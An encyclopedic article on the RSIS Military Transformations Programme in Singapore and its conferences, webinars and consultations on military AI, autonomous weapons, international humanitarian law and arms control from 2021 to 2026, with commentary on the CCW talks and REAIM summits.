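# Military AI events of the RSIS Military Transformations Programme in Singapore

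## The Programme and how its meetings work

The Military Transformations Programme ("the Programme") is a research group at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It studies how new technology affects armed forces. Since 2021 it has also run conferences, webinars and closed meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) in warfare, on weapons that act without a human operator, and on the rules that should govern both. Singapore's Ministry of Defence has been involved in the largest of these events.

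RSIS began in 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS). Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister and defence minister, said at the launch that the institute would let scholars work out what a fast-changing region meant for Singapore's security. In 2007 the institute became a school named after S. Rajaratnam, the country's first foreign minister. IDSS is now one of the school's five research centres. According to RSIS's *A Review of 2025*, IDSS houses ten programmes, some on countries such as China and Indonesia and others on subjects such as maritime security. One of them is the Military Transformations Programme, which dates from 2003. It is separate from the similarly named Military Studies Programme, which teaches officers of the Singapore Armed Forces.

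On its own page, RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme*, the group gives three priorities for its research:

- Military innovation: how AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology and the like may lead to new kinds of armament, looking as far ahead as 2040.
- Military-strategic competition: which armed forces gain an edge from these technologies, and what that does to stability in the region.
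- Governance and norms: how militaries regulate what they adopt, through non-binding norms, arms control, talks among many states and international law.

Most of the meetings fall under governance and norms. The term "disruptive technologies" links the priorities. RSIS uses it loosely for anything that could revolutionise warfare, so the conferences cover cyber operations and outer space as well as AI.

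Three people stand out in the Programme's work on military AI. At a book launch in June 2023, RSIS introduced Michael Raska, an assistant professor who writes on defence innovation, as the Programme's coordinator. By November 2024 Manoj Harjani, a research fellow, had taken over as coordinator, and Raska remained as an assistant professor. Harjani had worked on scenario planning in Singapore's civil service, which is relevant to the exercises at the 2024 conference. He and Mei Ching Liu, an associate research fellow, edited the report on that conference. In July 2026 the Programme's staff list showed Harjani and Liu in the same roles, along with two newer colleagues, Tran Thi Bich and Marine Ourahli, but no longer included Raska.

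### The weapons, the law and the two diplomatic processes

Two kinds of system come up often at the meetings. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, and much of the diplomatic argument is about which weapons the term should cover. Most proposals would include a drone that finds a radar and dives on it unprompted. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as which targets to attack, to a human who decides. One example is a program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve, which most proposals would not count as a LAWS even if the officer approves nearly everything on the list.

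The difference matters because diplomats have spent far more time on the weapons than on the software. Liu (2024) objected to this imbalance in *Military AI Governance*, arguing that armies will probably use decision-support systems more widely than the weapons.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish fighters from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply whatever weapon is used. How a commander can meet them when a machine selects the target, and who is responsible if it selects the wrong one, remain open questions.

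Governments discuss these questions in two separate processes. The older one, the CCW talks, brings together states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. By 2023, these states had been discussing LAWS for about a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text. Singapore is a party to the convention, according to *Disarmament*, from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

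REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, and produces political statements with no legal force. The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023 and ended in a joint call to action (Teeratanabodee, 2023, *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*). More than 50 countries endorsed it. Singapore hosted a consultation for Asia in February 2024 and co-hosted the second summit that September, where more than 60 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action" with principles for governing military AI.

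As a research group, the Programme has no vote in either process, and any influence it has comes through people. Flávio Soares Damico, the Brazilian ambassador who gave the keynote at the Programme's 2024 conference, had chaired the CCW's expert group on LAWS in 2022 and 2023. Raska joined the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on REAIM, a Dutch foreign ministry initiative, in 2024. The Programme's staff also represent RSIS at international meetings on AI and autonomous weapons. Ideas from the Programme's meetings could have reached diplomatic texts through these links, but the links do not show that any did.

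### Formats

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are for governments only. Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with academics and other non-officials, while Track 2 meetings have only non-officials, or officials speaking in a private capacity. Track 1.5 is useful when governments want to hear an argument without having to answer it formally.

The annual conference is the Programme's flagship and its main Track 1.5 event. The 2024 conference lasted a day and a half and was held in a Singapore hotel. RSIS's notice, *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024), states that attendance was by invitation only. The line-up included serving diplomats, scholars from Chinese, American and European institutions, and a director from Microsoft. The first day had a 20-minute keynote, followed by four 80-minute panels and closing remarks.

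On the second morning, participants instead split between two workshops. One used a method called Four Futures, in which small groups sketch what the world might look like in ten years under a given pattern. The organisers supplied a "continued growth" scenario as a model, and the groups worked on collapse, a world of strict limits, and a complete break with the present. The method needs no expertise or preparation. In the other workshop, participants warmed up by indicating how they felt about the effect of new technology on arms control and how much influence they thought countries had over it. They then listed obstacles to agreement, ranked them and proposed remedies. Such a ranking is more definite than a panel summary, but it records only what one invited group thought that morning.

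Few of the events are called roundtables, although the term is common for such meetings. "AI and Arms Control", held on 3 October 2023, was an hour-long, invitation-only roundtable on Zoom. The only speaker was Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss institute that trains officials, and RSIS listed Raska as moderator. RSIS also held an in-person roundtable on the future of war with the Dutch analyst Tim Sweijs on 31 October 2025, but AI was only part of the subject and RSIS (2025) named no programme as organiser.

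The Programme's webinars have a simpler format. It ran three in two weeks in October 2024, each with one outside researcher who gave a talk and then took questions. RSIS's *Emerging Issues in Military AI* (2024) summarises all three. An earlier webinar, in June 2023, launched a book that Raska had edited with Richard Bitzinger, an adjunct senior fellow at RSIS. The Geneva centre co-organised it, according to RSIS's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*.

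Meetings for officials serve other purposes. In February 2025 the Programme, the Ministry of Defence and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, held a three-day consultation on IHL and LAWS. RSIS's *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that defence, legal and foreign affairs officials from 16 countries took part. The consultation was one of a series UNIDIR was running in different regions to find out where states disagreed and what good practice already existed, and it involved no negotiation. Later in 2025 the Programme gave a workshop for officials from the region on confidence-building measures for military AI, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or opening hotlines, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. RSIS describes that workshop as capacity-building,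 which suggests that it aimed to teach at least as much as to collect views.

The table lists the main events since 2023, when the current run of conferences on disruptive technologies began. RSIS counts the 2024 conference as its fourth annual one, so the first would have been in 2021 if one was held every year. A dash means that RSIS names no partner.

| Date | Title | Format | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
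| 12 June 2023 | The AI Wave in Defence Innovation | Book launch webinar | Geneva Centre for Security Policy |
| 3 October 2023 | AI and Arms Control | Virtual roundtable | – |
| 2023 | Beyond Nuclear: Disruptive Technologies and Strategic Stability in the 21st Century | Annual conference | – |
| 3 October 2024 | Using Open-Source AI Tools to Assess Military AI Capabilities | Webinar | – |
| 9 October 2024 | Accountability for Military AI in International Law | Webinar | – |
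| 16 October 2024 | Employing AI in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (C3) Systems | Webinar | – |
| 7–8 November 2024 | Navigating Uncertainty: Arms Control in an Age of Disruptive Technologies | Annual conference | – |
| 11–13 February 2025 | How IHL applies to LAWS (subject) | Consultation for officials | Ministry of Defence; UNIDIR |
| 11–13 November 2025 | Strengthening Governance: Arms Control in an Age of Disruptive Technologies | Annual conference (Track 1.5) | – |
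| 2025 | Confidence-building measures for military AI governance (subject) | Workshop for officials | – |

The table stops at 2025 because no later event is confirmed. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because in July 2026, eight months after the 2025 conference, the Programme's page still listed the 2024 conference as the latest. The table omits a workshop on AI and China's security strategy held on 24 February 2026 because RSIS's China Programme convened it, according to RSIS's *AI’s Impact on China’s Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (2026).

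### Who writes the record

Outsiders depend on the rapporteurs for what they can learn about these meetings. Ng Xin Yu and Chloe Cadence Tay Ruiyi were the rapporteurs for the 2024 conference, and Harjani and Liu edited their report, RSIS's *Navigating Uncertainty* (2025). The report summarises each panel briefly and attributes points to "the panel" or "panellists". Where speakers disagreed, for instance over whether cyber operations need a binding treaty, the rapporteurs noted the disagreement but not who took which side.

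RSIS has published the rules for another of its events, a yearly gathering of senior officers. RSIS's *25th APPSMO Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior Military Officers* (2025) gives the rapporteurs' interpretation of the proceedings, in an account that participants neither reviewed nor approved. The event ran under a variation of the Chatham House Rule, the convention that people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it.

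A Chinese academic or a serving official can speak more freely when remarks are not attributed. But readers of the report cannot tell whether "the panel emphasised" means that four people agreed or that nobody contradicted one forceful speaker. The biographies at the back show who was on the programme, which narrows the possibilities a little.

The formal speeches are an exception. The 2024 report reproduces the keynote and closing remarks at length under the speakers' names, and both speakers were government representatives. It therefore attributes the officials' remarks to individuals but merges the academics' contributions. RSIS's webinar summaries attribute the talk to its speaker but don't name the questioners. The short account of the 2025 conference in RSIS's *Strengthening Governance* (2025) covers each panel in one sentence without names, and reports only the keynote and closing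 remarks in any detail.

### The Ministry of Defence

The ministry helps run the events as well as sending guests. It co-organised the February 2025 consultation. Damico opened his 2024 keynote by thanking both the ministry and RSIS for inviting him. Brigadier-General Ng Pak Shun, who headed the ministry's policy and strategy group, closed that conference, and Colonel Daxson Yap, director of its Defence Policy Office, closed the next. Both men warned against a "one size fits all" approach to regulation.

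Singapore has its own position to advance at these meetings. Ng Eng Hen (2025), then defence minister, said in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* that the country had set principles in 2021 for "responsible, robust, reliable and safe" AI in defence. It also supports REAIM and has endorsed a US-initiated declaration on military AI. But Ng said it was still unclear whether the world could reach consensus even on civilian uses.

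RSIS also lists the Ministry of Defence among its major sources of funding, along with the ministries of home affairs, foreign affairs, and culture, community and youth, and the National Security Coordination Secretariat. These bodies engage the school as a "knowledge partner" for research. RSIS gives no amounts and lists the funders for the school as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the money goes to the Programme or who pays for the conferences. The permanent secretary for defence, Chan Heng Kee, sits on the school's board of governors, which approves its plans and budgets.

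RSIS calls itself an autonomous school, and these arrangements do not prove that the ministry dictates what the school's researchers write. But they affect how much weight an event's conclusions deserve. If a conference in Singapore favours flexible norms over a treaty, that is weak evidence that Singapore is right to prefer them, since the ministry helped to invite the keynote speaker in 2024 and spoke last in both years.

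## Roundtables, webinars and summit sessions, 2021 to 2024

Much of the Programme's early work on military AI went into *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, a book edited by Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger and published in April 2023. The book grew out of a conference on AI that RSIS held in 2021. RSIS mentions the conference only as the book's origin and gives neither an exact date nor a list of speakers. It may have been the first of the annual conferences.

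Raska and Bitzinger begin *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* with three questions: how selected armies are bringing AI into their modernisation, what strategic effect military AI has, and what influences its adoption. Three general chapters cover military uses of AI, security risks after the COVID-19 pandemic, and ethics. The other seven cover Europe, the United States, China, Russia (which gets two), Japan and South Korea together, and Australia. Oddly, the book has no chapter on Singapore, where the project began, or on any other Southeast Asian country.

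RSIS presents the book as a comparison of the AI powers' similarities and differences. The nearest thing to an overall argument is *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a paper Raska wrote for a Japanese defence ministry symposium in December 2021. Raska noted that strategists had predicted since the 1980s that information technology would revolutionise war, but armies had mostly used it to improve the weapons they already had. He thought AI might be different for three reasons. The United States now faced a rival, China, that could match it. Commercial firms were developing much of the technology, and armed forces were adapting it. And software might come to shape human decisions in combat, or take them over. Even so, he concluded that success would depend less on the technology than on steady funding, expertise and institutions able to change.

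This is Raska's view, and his contributors may not share it. But one of them, Simona Soare, had already described a case that fits it in *European Defence and AI* (2021), part of a series of RSIS commentaries run with the Programme. She wrote that France was the only one of the 27 EU members with a dedicated strategy for AI in defence, that European forces were mainly using AI to upgrade programmes at least a decade old, and that joint spending on defence research had fallen in 2019 to about 31% of its 2007 level. These are mostly problems of money and coordination, although she also thought Europe needed to produce more advanced processors.

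### At the Hague summit

The Programme ran a panel and a workshop at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The panel had the same title as the book, which was published two months later, and the workshop was called "Pursuing Trustworthy AI Governance in Defence Innovation". The panellists were Raska, Soare, Samuel Bendett (who wrote one of the book's chapters on Russia), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and Wichuta Teeratanabodee, an analyst in the Programme. They compared how different regions were developing and governing military AI.

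Teeratanabodee was the only one of the five who had no part in the book. Her *Military AI Governance in East Asia* (2022) argued that the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean armed forces were pursuing AI while their countries' rules for it remained mainly civilian.

The panellists then led the workshop, where policymakers from various countries discussed the difficulties of governing military AI and possible solutions. RSIS does not report which solutions they favoured. Rickli also moderated the online book launch in June, for which RSIS listed six speakers.

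A month after the summit, Teeratanabodee published a critique of its call to action. She had three complaints:

- The text had no concrete plans. It invited states to develop national strategies but gave nobody a way to check whether they had.
- It treated military AI as one thing, although software that schedules supplies and a weapon that picks its own targets need different rules.
- Companies and civil society groups had no part in drafting it, even though the text itself stressed how much they mattered.

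She proposed that each endorsing state draw up a roadmap and that the next summit review progress. She also wanted delegates to work through scenarios, rating each use of AI by its autonomy and likely effect on civilians, and to bring companies and NGOs into the drafting. She added that she meant to help REAIM, not attack it.

The United States and China both endorsed the call to action, but one or both might have stayed away if it had required a published roadmap or if campaigners had helped write it. She only partly acknowledges this problem with her first and third complaints. Her second complaint is stronger, because sorting uses of AI by risk commits a government to very little.

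### Is nuclear governance a model for AI?

RSIS held the virtual roundtable "AI and Arms Control" on 3 October 2023 to consider whether the world needed a new body to regulate AI. The UN Security Council had held its first discussion of AI that July. The speaker, Simon Cleobury, had been Britain's deputy disarmament ambassador from 2017 to 2023. In the invitation, RSIS noted that some experts feared advancing AI could threaten human existence and thought the control of nuclear weapons might offer lessons. RSIS posed this as a question and did not indicate how Cleobury would answer it.

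The comparison is worth testing because much of nuclear arms control depends on physical facts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those members' civilian plants. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are very hard to make, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites, measure the material there and compare it with what the state has declared. Treaties between Washington and Moscow similarly relied on missile silos and bombers being large enough to count.

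Limits on military software are hard to verify. Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own targets but allowed drones that wait for a human order. The two could be physically identical, so an inspector would need to examine the code. Few armies would show it to a foreigner, and the owner could install another version the day after the inspector left. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium in nuclear arms control is probably the advanced chips that developers need in huge numbers to train the largest AI models. Tracking those chips could help enforce limits on such models, but it would do little about a drone that recognises tanks, because recognising tanks takes a far smaller model.

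AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states get access to civilian nuclear technology and accept inspections in return. AI is harder to control this way because so many people have it. Raska pointed out in 2021 that commercial firms now develop advanced technologies which militaries then adapt, and that smaller states such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel can develop military niches of their own. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect ordinary businesses, universities and rented computers, and there is no obvious bargain to offer them. Participants at the Programme's 2024 conference named dual use as one of the two most critical barriers to arms control.

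The nuclear model looks like a poor guide for rules on who may possess AI, but a better one for rules on conduct. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without having to count weapons, and rival armies could similarly agree to warn each other about accidents involving autonomous systems without having to count those systems.

### Judging an army's AI from outside

Analysts, like inspectors, have difficulty verifying military AI. Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, discussed the analysts' problem on 3 October 2024, in the first of the Programme's three webinars that month. Analysts can estimate the strength of a tank force from photographs, but the strength of military AI depends on the quality of the model, the data behind it and the skill of its users, all of which armies keep secret.

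RSIS reports that Gupta used an example in which researchers train AI models on open datasets to assess their military value, but gives no details. In an invented case of this kind, an analyst wants to know whether a country could find hidden artillery in satellite pictures. She trains a freely available image-recognition model on public pictures in which people have labelled the guns, then tests it on pictures it has not seen. If it finds most of the guns, a competent army with the same materials could probably do as well. The result is a rough minimum for what is possible. It does not show what a particular army has built, which an inspector would need to know.

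The audience focused on the data, which is the weak point. Datasets with real operational value are hard to obtain, and a model that does well on clear public images may fail on guns under netting in the snow. An enemy will also try to fool it. Raska had warned in 2021 that opponents could feed an AI system false data to produce wrong conclusions, and thought this might prove more disruptive than the AI itself. Participants also discussed whether war games could simulate military AI, and called for AI researchers and policymakers to work together more. War games could help show what commanders do with the system's output, which a test score doesn't measure. But someone still has to decide how well the simulated AI performs, and the data needed to decide that is scarce.

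The method also has an awkward side effect, because an openly published demonstration that public tools can find artillery helps anyone who wants to find it, not only analysts.

### Who answers for a war crime?

On 9 October, Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights spoke on accountability. Criminal law punishes people, and convicting someone of most war crimes requires proof that they acted with intent and knowledge. Greipl examined why it is hard to find a legal basis for punishing war crimes committed with AI systems, and how well existing solutions work.

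If a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in a valley and it destroys a convoy of ambulances instead, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that anyone committed a crime, even though the commander, operator, programmer and manufacturer all contributed to the deaths. Lawyers call this the accountability gap. The commander did not intend to hit ambulances and may have had good test results. The operator switched the weapon on but chose no target. The programmer wrote the recognition software years earlier and had never heard of the valley. The manufacturer is a company, and the International Criminal Court tries only individuals.

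A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use, but this leads to compensation, not prison. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. This doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which a machine cannot do. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a commander who kept using a weapon after it had hit civilians.

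Governments can also assign responsibility in advance. Megan Lamberth's *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), another commentary in the series run with the Programme, summarises the US Defense Department's rule as making the human operator responsible for AI systems. This makes it clear whom to discipline, but it does not establish the intent that a criminal court would look for. It could also leave a junior operator blamed for a design fault.

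The discussion moved from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. A human using such a system still chooses the target and can be held responsible, but participants worried that officers would exercise less judgement in decisions where the law requires it. According to RSIS, it remains uncertain how international humanitarian law or international criminal law would deal with this.

### AI in nuclear command and control

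Benjamin Zala of the Australian National University gave the last webinar, on 16 October. Nuclear command, control and communication systems include the sensors that detect an attack, the links that carry the warning to leaders, and the procedures for sending orders to forces. Leaders may have only minutes to decide after a warning, and AI could leave them more of that time by sorting the sensor data faster. RSIS wrote in announcing the talk that AI could also help to automate a response. This might strengthen deterrence, since an enemy would have less hope of escaping retaliation by striking first, but an automated system could also escalate a conflict that nobody wanted.

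Zala drew on past near misses, which RSIS does not list. The best-known near miss was in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the alert. Zala concluded that human oversight was important for reducing such risks, but accepted that AI could bring advantages.

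The audience questioned whether oversight would work. People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer may act on a false alert despite evidence against it, or overlook a real threat because the machine has not flagged it. Petrov doubted the system easily because it was new. An officer would find it much harder to overrule a system that had been right every day for ten years, so a more reliable system could make the remaining errors more dangerous.

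Someone also raised the possibility of training AI on human judgement, so that it would act with some of Petrov's caution. Such judgement is hard to turn into data, because there have been few serious false alarms and the records show what officers decided more clearly than why.

In November 2024, a month after the webinar, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear analogy supports this kind of rule on conduct. But the rule covers the order to fire and not the earlier warning stage, where automation bias starts.

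### The case for covering decision-support systems

Mei Ching Liu had already made the broader argument in June 2024. She traced the diplomats' preoccupation with weapons to Human Rights Watch, which published a report on "killer robots" in 2012 and launched a campaign against them the next year. The phrase helped start talks at the United Nations, but she argued that it now distorts the debate because people apply it to systems that are not weapons.

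Her main example was Lavender, a system that Israel has allegedly used in Gaza. Its developers reportedly trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then combined sources such as intercepted chats and social media data to estimate how likely a person was to belong to either group. A second system, the Gospel, allegedly identified buildings that militants used. In Ukraine, software has analysed radar and thermal images to locate likely enemy positions and recommend ways to attack them. In each case humans decided whether to strike, so rules written only for autonomous weapons would not apply.

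Liu thought the accountability gap might be smaller for these systems because a human decides, but she was concerned about the quality of that decision. Critics of Lavender say that its operators merely rubber-stamped its suggestions and that many civilians died as a result. If so, human review made little difference, and her point about accountability is weaker too. An officer who approves a name after a glance is easy to identify, but a court would still have to establish what he knew about the target.

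She also gave the opposing argument, that decision-support software can help a commander choose a less destructive weapon or estimate the harm to civilians, and so comply with IHL. Both arguments could be true of the same program, depending on how much time and information the officer has. This favours rules about use, such as a minimum standard of review before a strike, over a ban on the software.

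Liu wanted Singapore to use its standing in forums such as REAIM to draw attention to decision-support systems, and to train policymakers in the legal risks. REAIM was the easier place to start, since adding these systems to the CCW talks would have given states a second and vaguer category to argue over. A related question had come up at the Programme in 2021, when Raska observed that defence ministries were torn between confining their ethics work to LAWS and extending it to every AI system.

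Later work has moved toward Liu's position. The Global Commission on REAIM began at the Hague summit (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). Its final guidance, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), covers the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI as a whole, not only weapons. Jessica Dorsey, one of the experts who advised on the text, discussed the subject on the podcast Europe Inside Out. She endorsed another guest's argument that machines were not replacing humans so much as causing armies to reorganise humans around them.

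Serving officers have raised a related concern. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence summit in Singapore, senior officials warned in May 2026 that AI was leaving people too little time to decide, citing Ukraine and the conflict between the United States and Iran, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement of how often officers defer to the software. But if the officials are right about the time pressure, a rule that a human must approve each target will achieve little unless it also gives that person time to refuse.

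## The annual conferences on arms control, 2023 to 2025

The Programme's conferences from 2023 to 2025 form a series on arms control, which RSIS takes to cover how states develop and use weapons as well as how many they have. The 2022 conference, which RSIS's *Future Conflicts* (2022) calls a workshop, was about what Asian armed forces could learn from the war in Ukraine.

The series began with "Beyond Nuclear" on 21 and 22 November 2023. About 70 people attended, including 16 speakers from government, universities and industry. The conference dealt with strategic stability, a Cold War term for a situation in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first or build up its arsenal. New technology can upset this balance even if no country adds warheads. For example, a government that believes an enemy's software can find its hidden missile launchers may feel pressure to fire before it loses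 them. The five panels covered the history of the idea, AI and the big technology companies, and outer space, among other topics. In a workshop, participants imagined possible futures for arms control. RSIS describes the topics but reports no conclusions.

The 2024 conference, "Navigating Uncertainty", left a much fuller record.

### Damico on why arms control stalls

Flávio Soares Damico used his keynote to explain why disarmament talks so often fail. He borrowed an idea from the study of trade, that a government bargains with its own producers and consumers as well as with foreigners. In arms control, he said, the defence industry produces security and the public consumes it. The public cannot easily measure how much security it is getting, but the industry knows exactly how much a treaty would cost it in budget cuts. Those who stand to lose most therefore tend to capture the national position.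 Damico concluded that countries with powerful arms industries resist limits, while lightly armed countries ask for them.

He thought rival military powers could still collude. In talks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he said, other states could neither resist the five recognised nuclear powers when they agreed nor shift their positions when they disagreed. He said progress usually required leaders to overrule their own bureaucracies, as Reagan and Gorbachev had done.

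Damico accepted that disarmament talks need consensus, since an outvoted state could stay out of the treaty and keep the weapon while others gave it up. But consensus also gives every state a veto. He added that separate treaties for each type of weapon leave states with little to trade, because they cannot exchange a concession on one type for a concession on another.

The CCW talks have since borne out his point about the veto. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the talks failed to produce a mandate for treaty negotiations in November 2026 because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

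His point about industry has held up less well. France, Germany and Italy are among the world's largest arms exporters, yet in October 2026 they joined about 50 states in calling for a negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). An arms industry may make a government less willing to accept limits, but it does not determine the government's position. Russia also had a more immediate reason to refuse, since it was fighting a war in which both sides used drones heavily.

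Damico still thought states with few weapons could influence arms control. Latin American countries had made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone through the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and other regions had copied them. Public anger had helped bring about the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines. A large coalition wanted negotiations on LAWS, and he thought some technology companies would welcome rules because they feared a moral backlash.

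He described a race between the diplomats and the countries building the weapons, which might delay a treaty until the weapons already existed. Two trends favoured the builders. Jamming in Ukraine was cutting the link between drones and their operators, which gave armies a reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. Falling birth rates, especially in East Asia, were making soldiers scarcer.

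The mine ban is a less encouraging precedent than it looks. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW after its members failed to agree on one, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Lightly armed states can write a treaty without the great powers, but some of them may leave it when they feel threatened.

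### The military AI panel

The second of the four panels was about military AI, with Gaza and Ukraine as its main examples. The panellists observed that AI was speeding up human decisions. They wanted anyone assessing the risks to look closely at how far humans were involved, and to be especially careful where humans had little or no part. Private companies were leading development, and the technology was spreading fast because it has civilian uses. The panellists therefore wanted companies, civil society and academics to join the discussions on governance, which they said should include decision-support systems.

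The panel was also worried about China, which it said had been among the first states to call for a legally binding instrument on military AI but had since become passive and disengaged. The panel blamed rising tension with Washington and stricter controls by the United States and others on access to technology.

There was some evidence for this. China had endorsed the call to action from the first REAIM summit but not the Blueprint from the second, held two months before the conference. But its early support for binding rules was narrower than the panel's summary suggests. In 2018 China backed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that few armies would want, including the condition that nobody could switch them off once they had started. More recent evidence also counts against a lasting withdrawal. In APLN's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*,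 Tianjiao Jiang reads China's 2025 White Paper as a proactive shift towards governing AI, space and cyber technologies together. However, a White Paper is a statement of intent, and China could still do little in the talks.

The panel thought a treaty on LAWS would be hard to negotiate outside the CCW because states had little trust in each other and differed widely in their access to the technology and their reading of the law. It still wanted states to start by writing sound national rules and to use less formal meetings such as REAIM to build common ground.

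Of the remaining two panels, the cyber panel noted that the duties of private companies under international humanitarian law remain poorly defined, and the space panel complained that small states have too little voice in talks on weapons in orbit.

### Does the dispute divide North from South?

The military AI panel said the Global South wanted to prohibit LAWS, while the Global North preferred "soft law", meaning non-binding principles and declarations. The panel's examples were the REAIM Blueprint and the US-initiated declaration on military AI.

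States' recorded positions are less clearly divided. Two days before the conference, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. When the full Assembly voted that December, the UN recorded only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against. These votes were for more discussion rather than a ban, so the states in favour could still disagree about where the discussion should lead.

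Positions on an actual treaty are a better test. In November 2026 seven countries led the push to negotiate one within a year: Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand from the North, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama from the South. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) includes the Guardian's list of them. In 2023 India, which often presents itself as a voice of the Global South, voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

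The panel also compared policies on two different subjects. The ban it attributed to the South concerns LAWS, while the soft law it attributed to the North covers military AI in general. A government can support both, as France and Germany have done.

The North no longer agrees on soft law either. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. A year later it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The main practical step in the text was a three-day meeting to exchange views, but the American delegation said that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The panel had wondered whether the incoming Trump administration would be less keen on dialogue with China, but the change went beyond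 relations with China.

In the panel's defence, many southern governments asked for a ban years before most European ones showed interest in a treaty. But the panel itself said that fewer than 20 states from the Global South regularly contribute to the UN discussions on LAWS, a small sample from which to infer what the South wants. By late 2026, the clearer divide was between a few military powers, led by Russia and the United States, and a majority that included states from both North and South.

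### Is existing law enough?

The panel also judged existing law, including IHL, insufficient for the challenges of military AI. Few states deny that IHL applies. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, affirms that it does. The dispute is over whether general rules give an army enough guidance.

A commander might release a weapon that will circle over a town for six hours and attack any rocket launcher it recognises. International humanitarian law requires her to judge beforehand whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It does not specify how long the weapon may search before someone must repeat that judgement, or how predictable its behaviour must be. More than 100 states have argued for new law because, they say, such weapons raise entirely new problems.

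The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, and Britain has long argued that existing law is adequate. This view is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. The law already forbids commanders to use a weapon if they cannot distinguish fighters from civilians when using it. Many states must also review the legality of any new weapon before adopting it. A treaty drafted now could rely on definitions that soon become outdated, or prohibit a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the artillery it would replace.

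States have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, although IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. National legal reviews are usually secret, so other countries cannot tell how strict they are. It is reasonable to call IHL's guidance on autonomy insufficient, but armies using AI today still operate under law.

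### The two workshops

Both workshops on the second morning used exercises from futures studies. The Four Futures exercise is based on the work of Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, who found that most stories about the future fit one of four types. The groups spent 35 minutes discussing arms control in 2034 and then had 45 minutes to outline a scenario of their assigned type, which they presented after the break.

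In one scenario, arms control kept pace with technology, but the growth of private chipmakers weakened America's interest in defending Taiwan. Its allies then lost faith in its security guarantees, and the Western-centred system of arms control suffered. Participants thought the system would still survive, citing the aftermath of the Second World War. In another scenario, weapons spread without control until a major crisis forced fundamental changes. Participants thought a catastrophe could speed up agreement on new rules. Damico similarly observed that the Cuban Missile Crisis quickly led to steps to reduce nuclear risk. Participants disagreed about whether disruptive technologies would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

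Assigning each group a type of future is useful because it makes people work through futures they would otherwise dismiss. But the results are not forecasts, because a group told to describe a collapse will describe one whatever its members expect.

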